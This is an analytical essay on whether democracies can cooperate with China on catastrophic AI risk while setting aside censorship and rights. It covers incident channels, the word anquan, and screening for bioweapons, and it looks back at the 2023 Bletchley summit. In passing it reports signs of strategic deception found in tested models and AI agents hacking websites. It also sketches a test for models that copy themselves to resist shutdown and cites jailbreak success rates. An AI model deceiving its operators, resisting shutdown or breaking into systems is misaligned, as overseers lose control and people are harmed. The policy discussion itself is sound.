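# Cooperating with authoritarian states on catastrophic AI risk while keeping values out of it

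## What separation means, and why it is debated

Some governments and researchers want democracies to work with China and other authoritarian states on a few catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, while leaving censorship, surveillance and human rights out of the agreement. These are the risks that AI will cause mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, through malfunction or misuse. Supporters think rivals can handle such dangers together without settling how a state should treat its citizens. Critics doubt that the issues can be kept separate, and some think separating them does harm even when it succeeds.

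A September 2026 agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping is a minimal example of the proposal. Meeting in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel through which their governments would alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the White House fact sheet, which pairs the channel with a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from China's state news agency, lists the same two items but uses the term AI. Neither passage mentions surveillance or speech.

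Such a channel could help Washington and Beijing avoid mistaking an intrusion by AI agents for a deliberate attack. OpenAI, the American developer, had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If similar agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in a passage in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel's purpose on 10 November but did not say that it was running, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

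### The terms of the dispute

The incident channel belongs to a narrow agenda, meaning a list of topics for cooperation limited to dangers that every party wants to avoid. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, gave two examples in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024), which advised Britain on what to raise in Beijing. He argued that no government wants a terrorist to build a bioweapon easily or a powerful AI system to lie to its developers. He would leave off the list China's legal requirement that AI-generated content reflect "core socialist values", which he thinks undermines British commitments to free expression. That requirement is an example of value-laden governance, meaning rules on AI that depend on a view of rights, speech, privacy or the proper power of the state.

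Governments can link the two kinds of topic or compartmentalize them. Linkage makes progress on one issue conditional on the other side's conduct on another. For example, VOA reported that Beijing has tied larger purchases of American farm goods to tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Compartmentalization means negotiating one issue on its own terms, whatever happens on the others. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent said in interviews that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. He added that a scandal over the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent did not come up at the meeting, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

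Critics fear that cooperation will give authoritarian governments legitimacy and make their partners complicit in abuses. Legitimacy is acceptance, by citizens or by other states, that a government, institution or rule has a right to its authority. Singer noted that China's leaders repeatedly praise the role of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which invited them. Taking part in such a summit helps a government present itself as having a right to help make the rules. Complicity is sharing responsibility for another's wrong by knowingly contributing to it. A government that supplies monitoring software, knowing that the partner's police will use it against dissidents, is complicit in that use.

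### One Chinese word for safety and security

Even a narrow agenda requires naming the dangers it covers, and translation makes this harder. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In an AI policy document, it can refer to extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models, or the policing of politically sensitive content, as a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2024) explained. The analysis sometimes uses "safety/security" because the Chinese text does not make clear which is meant.

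The ambiguity has already led to a dispute over evidence. In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI and Huawei signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Singer saw it as a sign of "surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville disagreed in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), pointing to standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released in March 2025 with input from 10 of the 17 signatories.

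Under those standards, a developer must guard against 31 main risks, with breaches of core socialist values listed first. The developer must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. A body involved in drafting the standards helped write a set of sample questions that treTaiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity" and advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised government policy. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

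This is good evidence that when a Chinese party signs a statement about *anquan*, other signatories can't tell from the word which danger it has in mind. It is weaker evidence about what Chinese developers think of loss of control, since a company can censor its chatbot on the regulator's orders and still worry about a system that escapes its operators. Colville grants that some of the 31 risks match international standards. The ambiguity matters to negotiators because an agreement on "AI safety" could cover censorship without anyone noticing, while an agreement on bioweapons or on agents that break into power grids leaves much less room for it.

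### The argument for keeping values out

The reasoning for separation runs in four steps:

1. The danger crosses borders.
2. No state can remove it alone.
3. Agreement on values is out of reach.
4. Agreement on practice does not need agreement on values.

Few people in the debate dispute that the danger crosses borders. An engineered pathogen spreads no matter whose model helped design it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing adds the danger that one state mistakes a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by another. Her view appears in a 2026 survey of Chinese opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

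The claim that no state can remove the danger alone is easier to dispute. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, defended it with a forecast. They argued that export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, only delay the country's development of very powerful AI, because skilled engineers can do a great deal with limited hardware. They expected others to then copy what the United States and China build. If so, American precautions would cover only American systems. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has also warned that competition between countries may lead each to invest too little in safe development.

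Someone who expects the United States to stay far ahead can reject this step. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Trump claimed America led by at least a year and said he would "rather not integrate" with China. But a lead does not make the other side's systems safe, and a model that is a year behind can still help a terrorist. Confidence in a lead may even favour talks, because it gives Trump more leeway to approve them, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in The Straits Times.

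Supporters of cooperation are as pessimistic about values as its critics are. Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Brundage and Werner see an opening in Trump's preference for deals based on shared interests, because an administration that has stopped defending a liberal international order has one less dispute with Beijing. They also advise Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to destabilize the Communist Party's authority. That would be a statement about the Party's rule, which goes well beyond leaving values out of one agreement. A critic who would accept a narrow incident channel could reasonably reject the reassurance.

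The claim that people can agree on practice without agreeing on values has a history in legal theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argued that people who disagree about fundamental principles settle legal disputes by agreeing on the result and on narrow, low-level reasons for it. When they disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges with opposed theories of free speech may both find that a given leaflet is lawful. Applied to AI, this suggests that an American official and a Chinese official can both use an incident channel, even if one wants it to protect an open society and the other wants it to protect Party rule.

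*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular doctrines and practices. In diplomacy, a shared statement about keeping AI "under human control" is a formula that each side can interpret as it likes, while a communication channel with named officials at each end is a practice.

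Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea into AI policy as a way for researchers, rather than states, to cooperate. They wanted people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with people who worry about more distant and extreme ones. They recommend the method when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent, and both conditions fit the US–China case well. Their warnings also fit. Such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where the common ground ends. They are stopgaps, and a hasty one may cut short a conversation that would have produced a better result. A badly drafted one may settle on principles so vague that they hide the dispute without producing any policy. The September agreement runs this last risk. The Straits Times reported that the investor Stephen Wu asked whether its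 text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Under a broad reading of *anquan*, it could also mean a chatbot that spreads banned political material.

In 2020, a team from Cambridge and Beijing wrote a paper on cooperation between cultures. According to CSER's summary, the team attributed part of the difficulty to the belief that Chinese and Western values are irresolvably opposed. The team drew on Sunstein and on the philosopher John Rawls's related idea of overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral doctrines support the same principles for their own reasons. Critics have objected that norms with so many different justifications end up thin and fragile. The team answered that a norm is sturdier with several independent supports than with one.

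The answer is persuasive when the goal is avoiding human extinction. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, observes that all accounts of aligning AI with human interests reject a system that threatens the survival of the species. However, the analogy with law is incomplete, because Washington and Beijing have no equivalent of the court system that enforces the rulings of Sunstein's judges. An agreement between the two governments lasts only as long as each finds it useful.

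### Chinese support, with conditions

Several Chinese scholars also favour a narrow agenda, although their views are not government policy. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes how they differ. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers specific topics, such as exchanges on safety evaluation and parallel exercises on AI emergencies. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao would add employment, climate, and ethical and legal questions, some of which would bring values back into the talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a limited scope and reciprocity. She writes that China would not accept a passive role in compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also worries that Washington will stretch the term "AI security" far enough to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific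 exchange. People in both capitals fear that the other side will not respect the boundary.

### What the critics claim

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) that Beijing "weaponizes" cooperation on public goods. They cite Chinese help in getting petroleum into North Korea despite sanctions that China had voted for, the withholding of early information about COVID-19, and record building of coal plants alongside climate pledges. On AI, they predicted that Beijing would trade its cooperation on safety for easier access to American technology, break the resulting agreements and then ask for more. The sanctions case is the most relevant, since China had accepted a specific duty there. The coal case is weaker evidence, because a state can build power plants without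 breaking a vague pledge. The Shenzhen meeting is slight evidence against the prediction, because the leaders agreed on human control of military AI and Bessent still promised restrictions on chips, though what Beijing asked for in private is unknown.

The objection that participation confers legitimacy would remain even if China kept every promise. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) warned policymakers not to mistake the absence of visible opposition to AI in China for public consensus, because the authorities have silenced the journalists, labour advocates and human rights lawyers who would otherwise object. A foreign government that treats Chinese regulators as the voice of Chinese society therefore credits them with a consent that nobody was free to withhold. Cai's demand for reciprocity makes the problem harder, because Beijing wants to be recognised as an equal author of the rules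 and these critics do not want to give it that recognition. An incident hotline requires little such recognition, since even armies at war can share one, but a jointly written testing standard requires more.

Complicity is a separate charge because it concerns the responsibility of the government that stays silent, not the reputation of its partner. HRF holds that pursuing guardrails on AI must not mean ignoring censorship, surveillance and repression. It asks for "clear-eyed caution" and does not reject cooperation outright. The strength of the charge largely depends on how far the silence extends. A government can leave surveillance out of a bioweapons agreement and still condemn it at the United Nations. If the government accepts general silence as Beijing's condition for talks, it gives up that public criticism, and the charge becomes stronger. Even then, on the definition above, the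 critic must show that the government knowingly contributed to the repression by staying silent.

Supporters of engagement concede that help can be diverted to other uses. AI is dual use, meaning the same knowledge can serve a protective purpose and a harmful or competitive one. Brundage and Werner admit that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined", and Singer wants Britain to examine every technical exchange for the risk that it improves Chinese AI. Force Distance Times cites the precedent of Westinghouse, an American reactor maker whose AP1000 design became central to China's nuclear program under a 2006 agreement. Over the following decade, entities with ties to the Chinese government stole the company's data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

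Leakage can also aid repression. Chinese developers must keep a large, regularly updated bank of test questions for political content. Laboratories use the same kind of tool to check whether a model will explain how to culture a pathogen, so better testing methods could improve both kinds of test. This risk is small for an alert about a runaway agent but much greater for an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, which Bessent expects from the new dialogue.

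## Which AI risks can be discussed without settling values

Several researchers have proposed agendas for talks between Washington and Beijing. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would limit the talks to extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. His Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests testing whether a model can discover a novel pathogen or deliberately evade its human operator. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua would begin with cyberattacks and biological misuse (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

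Biology appears on all three lists, but Xiao adds disinformation, fraud, jobs, education and the protection of children. None includes mass surveillance, which The Straits Times named as a potential flashpoint between the two countries. The listed topics differ a good deal in how far negotiators can get before they have to take a position on rights or state power.

### Where the two countries' documents agree

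In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The team left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its domestic audience. Agreement between domestic documents is stronger evidence of common ground than a summit text signed by both countries.

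Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages by type of risk and method of governance. Most of the categories came from AGORA, an archive of AI rules at Georgetown University. The team added a category for "dangerous capabilities", which covers help with weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-replication. Two authors then graded the overlap in each category separately and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also key differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

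| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
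| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement between the US and China is strongest on transparency and reliability, which are ordinary qualities of a good product, rather than on catastrophic risks. Agreement on dangerous capabilities gets the same grade as agreement on bias and discrimination, a topic that depends heavily on one's view of rights. Shared wording is a poor guide to whether a topic is free of values. American and Chinese documents both name ethnicity, sex and religion as grounds of discrimination, but that hardly means the two governments agree on how to treat a religious minority.

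The grade for dangerous capabilities also combines topics on which the overlap varied. The overlap was quite strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chinese documents contained little about persuasion by AI, and they discussed self-replication and escape from human control far less than American documents did.

The comparison is now dated on both the American and Chinese sides. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the federal executive, many of them from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect continuity on technical standards and national security. Chinese thinking has moved towards the American concerns of 2024. A September 2026 column on Jewish World Review's site cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that concern in China has shifted from what AI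 systems can say to what they can do. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The overlap on loss of control is probably larger now than it was in the 2024 documents.

An earlier survey, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), supports this conclusion. Wasil and Durgin searched for public statements by officials and senior experts, using the Chinese terms for artificial general intelligence, existential risk and alignment. They found a Peking University paper warning that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. They also found the director of a Guangzhou laboratory describing systems that harm people to protect themselves. Because they were looking for statements that acknowledge extreme risks,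 their results show that some prominent Chinese experts hold such views, but not how common those views are.

Under China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, developers should be cautious with models that can deceive humans or copy themselves. The requirements also list content that incites "subversion of state power" among the main risks. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) say that China's focus is widening from political control to other risks, and they point to a September 2025 government framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and AI replicating beyond human control.

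### Three categories and what they let in

Xiao proposes organising the official talks by the three categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit. China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The United States is not on the published list of nominating countries, so an American negotiator might not regard the categories as neutral.

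As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, set them out, the categories are:

- **Malicious use:** criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on labour markets and on human autonomy.

The 2026 edition already has a narrower scope than its predecessor, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues now leave such broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel.

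Xiao narrows the category further, from "malicious use" to "misuse by nonstate actors". Bengio and colleagues set no such limit, and they report that groups associated with states are using AI in cyber operations. Xiao's heading excludes a government's own hacking and its tracking of dissidents before the talks begin. This is a decision about whose abuses count, though few readers would look for one in a heading. Supporters of a narrow agenda may welcome the exclusion, since neither government is likely to discuss its own operations.

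Systemic risks are harder to discuss without settling values. Misuse involves someone who intends harm, and a malfunction involves a system that fails at its task, but a systemic risk can arise even when the AI works as designed and people use it lawfully. The harm lies in what happens to society as a whole, so a negotiator needs some idea of what society ought to look like to call the result harmful.

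Job loss is the clearest example of an AI risk that raises questions of values. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua, Sun Chenghao asks how the two countries can stop AI from causing structural unemployment and worsening inequality. Any answer involves a view on how much the state should redistribute. Sun also lists the erosion of social trust by deepfakes, and in the same collection Xiao counts large-scale disinformation among the serious risks that cross borders. Bengio and colleagues classify manipulation as malicious use, which requires intent. If the harm is instead defined as a loss of social trust, an accurate but unsettling report can seem to cause it too.

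*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, goes further and makes "information integrity" a separate category from catastrophic risk. It ranks information integrity among the three most pressing concerns, while catastrophic risks get "forward-looking assessment" because so little is known about what would trigger them. The category is not simply a Chinese demand, since a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme behind the paper and several European experts contributed. Democracies also worry about faked election videos. But China also views AI's security risks in terms of whether the regime and the Party will survive, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, and some governments could apply the term to genuine videos of protests as well as faked ones.

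Xiao calls systemic risks perhaps the "least politically sensitive" category and the easiest place to show goodwill. She is probably right about exchanging experience, since officials can compare retraining schemes without revealing secrets or making commitments. Common rules would be harder because, to regulate children's chatbots together, for example, the two governments would have to agree on what a child should not read and whether every user must prove their age.

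### Loss of control: shared tests and incident notices

Suppose the two governments want to guard against a model that copies itself to other computers and resists shutdown. Laboratories in each country could first put a model in a sealed, simulated computer network, tell it that a shutdown is coming, and record whether it tries to copy itself out. They could compare results without agreeing about free speech.

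Chinese researchers already do related work. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models across seven areas of extreme risk in July 2025 and saw warning signs of strategic deception in several, according to Knight and Singer. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said his company had found similar results.

The test needs a threshold for how often a model may try to escape before its developer has to act. Setting it requires a judgment about how much danger people will accept in exchange for a useful product, but two governments could make that judgment together while disagreeing completely about rights.

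Someone then needs the power to stop the model, which makes a value judgment unavoidable. In 2023, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for the immediate termination of any system that crosses agreed red lines, along with all its copies. They also wanted developers to convince regulators in advance that their systems would not cross those lines. A regulator who can shut down any company's model has great power over private business. Sheehan names that power, along with free speech, as a point where Chinese regulation conflicts with American values. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts at home for its own reasons and the two compare approaches to testing. Binding agreements would be a bonus. The parallel approach keeps values out of the talks but leaves each side free to do nothing.

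Incident notices can be written without taking a view on rights. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the Tsinghua collection about military AI, proposes a minimal template. The sender would report when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident investigators are about who caused it, any signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain it. The purpose is to find out whether an anomaly is real and spreading, and to leave blame for later.

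Deciding which events deserve a notice may well require settling values. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, property loss or "infringement of rights". A government that adopted this definition would have to say whose rights it meant, and under which country's law. Negotiators could avoid the question by listing specific events, such as unauthorised entry into a power grid or a hospital network. But Beijing could ask for its internet filtering system to be covered, and if Washington agreed, it would be promising to warn China about threats to a tool of censorship.

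Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes extending the existing crisis channels to cover AI-generated content. During a major incident, both governments would have a few hours to consult each other and verify a video before responding politically. Dong's stated priority is stability, "not truth itself", and the pause would apply to governments, not to newspapers or social media users. The proposal avoids most of the dispute over speech as long as neither government uses those hours to suppress a video that turns out to be genuine.

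### Bioweapons: screening users and queries

Xiao argues in the Tsinghua collection that neither country benefits if individuals or small groups gain capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories. Existing safeguards are uneven. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which standard tricks for bypassing safety controls drew harmful responses from an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems.

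For a model that runs on its developer's servers, turning the shared concern into protection takes roughly five steps:

1. Decide which biological knowledge is dangerous.
2. Test whether the model supplies it.
3. Scan users' queries for attempts to obtain it.
4. Distinguish legitimate researchers from other users.
5. Suspend or report anyone who still looks suspicious.

China and the United States have approached testing differently. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked think tank filed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a subcategory with gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much AI adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet. A model that recites a public textbook could fail a test for forbidden content but pass one for added danger. The think tank has since renamed its category, and scientists could probably agree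 on a method.

The third step requires a value judgment, because scanning queries means monitoring the people who write them. China's 2024 requirements show how easily such scanning can be used for censorship. Providers must use keywords and classification models to check what users type. They must suspend anyone who enters "illegal, unhealthy" information (in Wasil and Durgin's translation) three times in a row or five times in a day. The same system would catch questions about pathogens if it had a different list of banned topics.

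Distinguishing researchers from other users makes the monitoring more intrusive. Current safeguards sometimes block biodefense scientists by mistake, and Knight and Singer want tools that can tell legitimate uses from dangerous ones. Such tools work much better with information about who the user is, but someone then has to decide who keeps the records, for how long, and whether the police may read them. These are questions of privacy, the one risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap. That grade may partly reflect their choice of documents, since they did not examine China's general law on personal information. Even so, biological misuse is one of the easiest dangers to agree on, and this measure against it depends on privacy, which is one of the hardest subjects.

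Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries discuss content filters and usage restrictions, because these tools operate outside the model and reveal little about how it works. Discussing them is therefore relatively unlikely to expose trade secrets, but a censor could still reuse them just as easily.

An agreement could stop before the third step. It might cover shared approaches to testing for biological capabilities, or better physical security at biological laboratories, which Singer thinks countries will need to adopt globally. Each government would then decide for itself how to screen queries. Developers can't screen queries when people download a model and run it on their own machines, and open models dominate China's AI industry. Restricting the release of such models would address this gap, but it would start a dispute over who may publish what.

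### Terrorists, criminals and other "non-state actors"

Governments can write a rule against bioweapons by describing an act, such as growing a listed pathogen, but a rule against terrorists first requires a value judgment about who the terrorists are. Xiao wants the two governments to cooperate against terrorist organisations, transnational criminal groups and "other malicious nonstate actors". The chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 also named extremist groups.

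Governments disagree about who counts as a terrorist or an extremist. China's 2024 requirements list promoting terrorism and extremism as a violation of core socialist values, alongside inciting subversion and damaging national unity. Someone whom Beijing accuses of damaging national unity may look to an American official like a peaceful campaigner for Tibetan autonomy. Beijing has also presented its mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. Two governments could promise to stop terrorists from using AI while each keeps its own definition, but they would have to confront the difference once one asked the other for a suspect's account data.

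Negotiators can put off the problem by defining acts and targets instead of people. Xiao's own proposals include a list of protected types of infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest a working group on keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors. It would build on both countries' concern about the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which can be defined as theft regardless of the thief's politics.

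This approach works less well for disinformation, which Xiao also places under misuse, because governments disagree about what counts as disinformation. Compatible watermarks are the easier part of her proposal, since a label showing which AI tool produced an image requires no agreement about what is true, although a label identifying the person who made it could expose an anonymous critic to the police. Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap on watermarking, and they suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on tracing the origin of content, involve Chinese companies. Xiao also proposes "coordinated responses" to AI-generated disinformation, which would require the two governments to agree on which posts are false.

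## Bletchley Park, 2023: China invited to part of a summit

Britain tried a version of the narrow agenda in 2023, when it invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The summit was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Rishi Sunak's government let China into the open sessions but reserved talks on testing and national security for a smaller group of "like-minded" governments.

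### The invitation and its critics

News of the invitation came out on 19 September (Heren, 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*). The timing was awkward because police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. Ministers went ahead because of China's standing as a technology power, according to AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. They treated the spying allegation and the AI invitation as separate matters and pursued both at the same time.

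Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, urged him to cancel the invitation (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). She wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as "a means of state control". She also argued that nobody could reasonably expect Beijing to keep to anything it agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. She cited Britain's ongoing removal of the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network as a precedent.

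Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with Beijing made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who also wanted a tougher line on China, thought the invitation was broadly good news. He did not want to shut China out before the conversation had begun. He accepted that China might watch what others did and then go its own way, and he feared that dictatorships would use AI to detect dissent before it happened.

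Sunak replied that no strategy for AI could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. This is a better answer to Duncan Smith than to Truss, because a government can be oppressive and still be necessary to a strategy. When the summit ended, Sunak said that events had refuted both those who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything. But China's signature could not disprove Truss's prediction that it would break its promises.

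### Who sat in which room

The agenda was broader than the phrase "frontier risks" suggests. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four roundtables on risk for the first day. Three covered misuse in biology and cyberattacks, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered the integration of AI into society, including election disruption, bias, online safety and global inequality.

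On the second day the programme split into two tracks. Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, brought ministers back together to agree next steps. Forrest and Devlin had reported beforehand that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day. China's science ministry later said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

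| Session | Subject | What is known of China's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November, opening plenary | Opening statements | Wu spoke |
| 1 November, roundtables | Frontier risks and ways to reduce them | Wu joined the discussions, though it is unclear which ones |
| 2 November, Sunak's meeting | Testing, including for national security risks | China is not on the official list of participants |
| 2 November, ministers' roundtables | Next steps, disinformation in elections, benefits of AI | Wu probably attended at least one |

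The last entry is an inference. The Chinese ministry called the meeting "ministerial", which fits Donelan's track, but the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) name only the British ministers who chaired the meetings. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary published by the University of Southampton, places Wu at the closed-door meetings of government leaders. That is possible, because a country could have attended Sunak's meeting without joining its statement. The Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal on testing.

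Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions because like-minded countries would be working together in them. Reuters noted that Wu was also junior to the other participants. He was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and the British government would not comment on whether he had been there. Ministers most likely kept quiet because they wanted China's participation without the pictures that would have angered their own party.

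The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in Sunak's meeting: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and Britain, along with ten companies. They planned to test new models before and after release for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments would develop shared methods, exchange staff and carry out this testing with others that had "aligned interests".

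Britain therefore divided the summit mainly by participant. China attended the first day, when the programme included value-laden topics such as bias and elections. Britain left the testing of models for dangerous capabilities to the group without China, though this topic fits a narrow agenda much better. Security explains the choice, since a test for help with bioweapons can reveal a model's capabilities. But it meant that Britain never tried the strictest form of the proposal at Bletchley, in which rivals work together on catastrophic risks alone.

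### What China signed and what it promoted

On the first day, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed on a common approach to identifying AI risks and ways to reduce them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and other measures. It also encourages them to be transparent about their plans, but only as "context-appropriate", which is vague enough to suit a government that wants to decide what the public should know.

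The signatories also listed human rights, privacy and bias among the matters that need attention, but did not define these terms or say what anyone had to do about them. Such wording, known as constructive ambiguity, lets each side sign the same text and read it in its own way. The British could say they had kept human rights in the text, while China accepted no new duty towards its citizens.

China also had its own programme to present, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier. Its principles stress national sovereignty and oppose "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development of AI. Wu promoted the initiative at Bletchley and held bilateral talks with other delegations, according to Pandaily's *Chinese Representatives Attend the AI Safety Summit*. The state-run China Daily reported that he offered in the opening plenary to help build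 an open and fair international framework (Gale and Xing, 2023, *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*).

Other parts of the Chinese message appealed to governments outside the West. The delegation asked for developing countries to have more representation in global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Wu also called for countries to share AI knowledge and release the technology on open-source terms, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post that quoted him. Open release makes it harder to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, but a poorer country with no leading AI company may still prefer it to a testing scheme run by rich countries.

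The summit gave the initiative a modest platform. Wu shared the opening stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Chinese media reported his remarks, which audiences could take as a sign of recognition. But the other signatories did not endorse the initiative in the Declaration, and Xi had launched it without British help. There is also no good evidence that Wu's remarks at Bletchley led any government to support it. Sunak's closed meeting may have helped Beijing about as much as the invitation did, because the initiative opposes exclusive groups of that kind.

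### A network of institutes without China

Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and the United States announced one too. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes a participant it calls "Yi", apparently the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi. He argued that every country should have such an institute and that the institutes should work together in a network.

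Governments built the network but left China out. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. All of them except Kenya were on the list for Sunak's testing session a year earlier, so the small group at Bletchley became the core of a lasting institution. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

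China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025 during the Paris summit. The association brings together existing universities, laboratories and research institutes, whereas Britain's institute began as a government agency with its own testers. A foreign institute that wants to compare test results therefore has to work out which member does the testing and how far that member can speak for the state.

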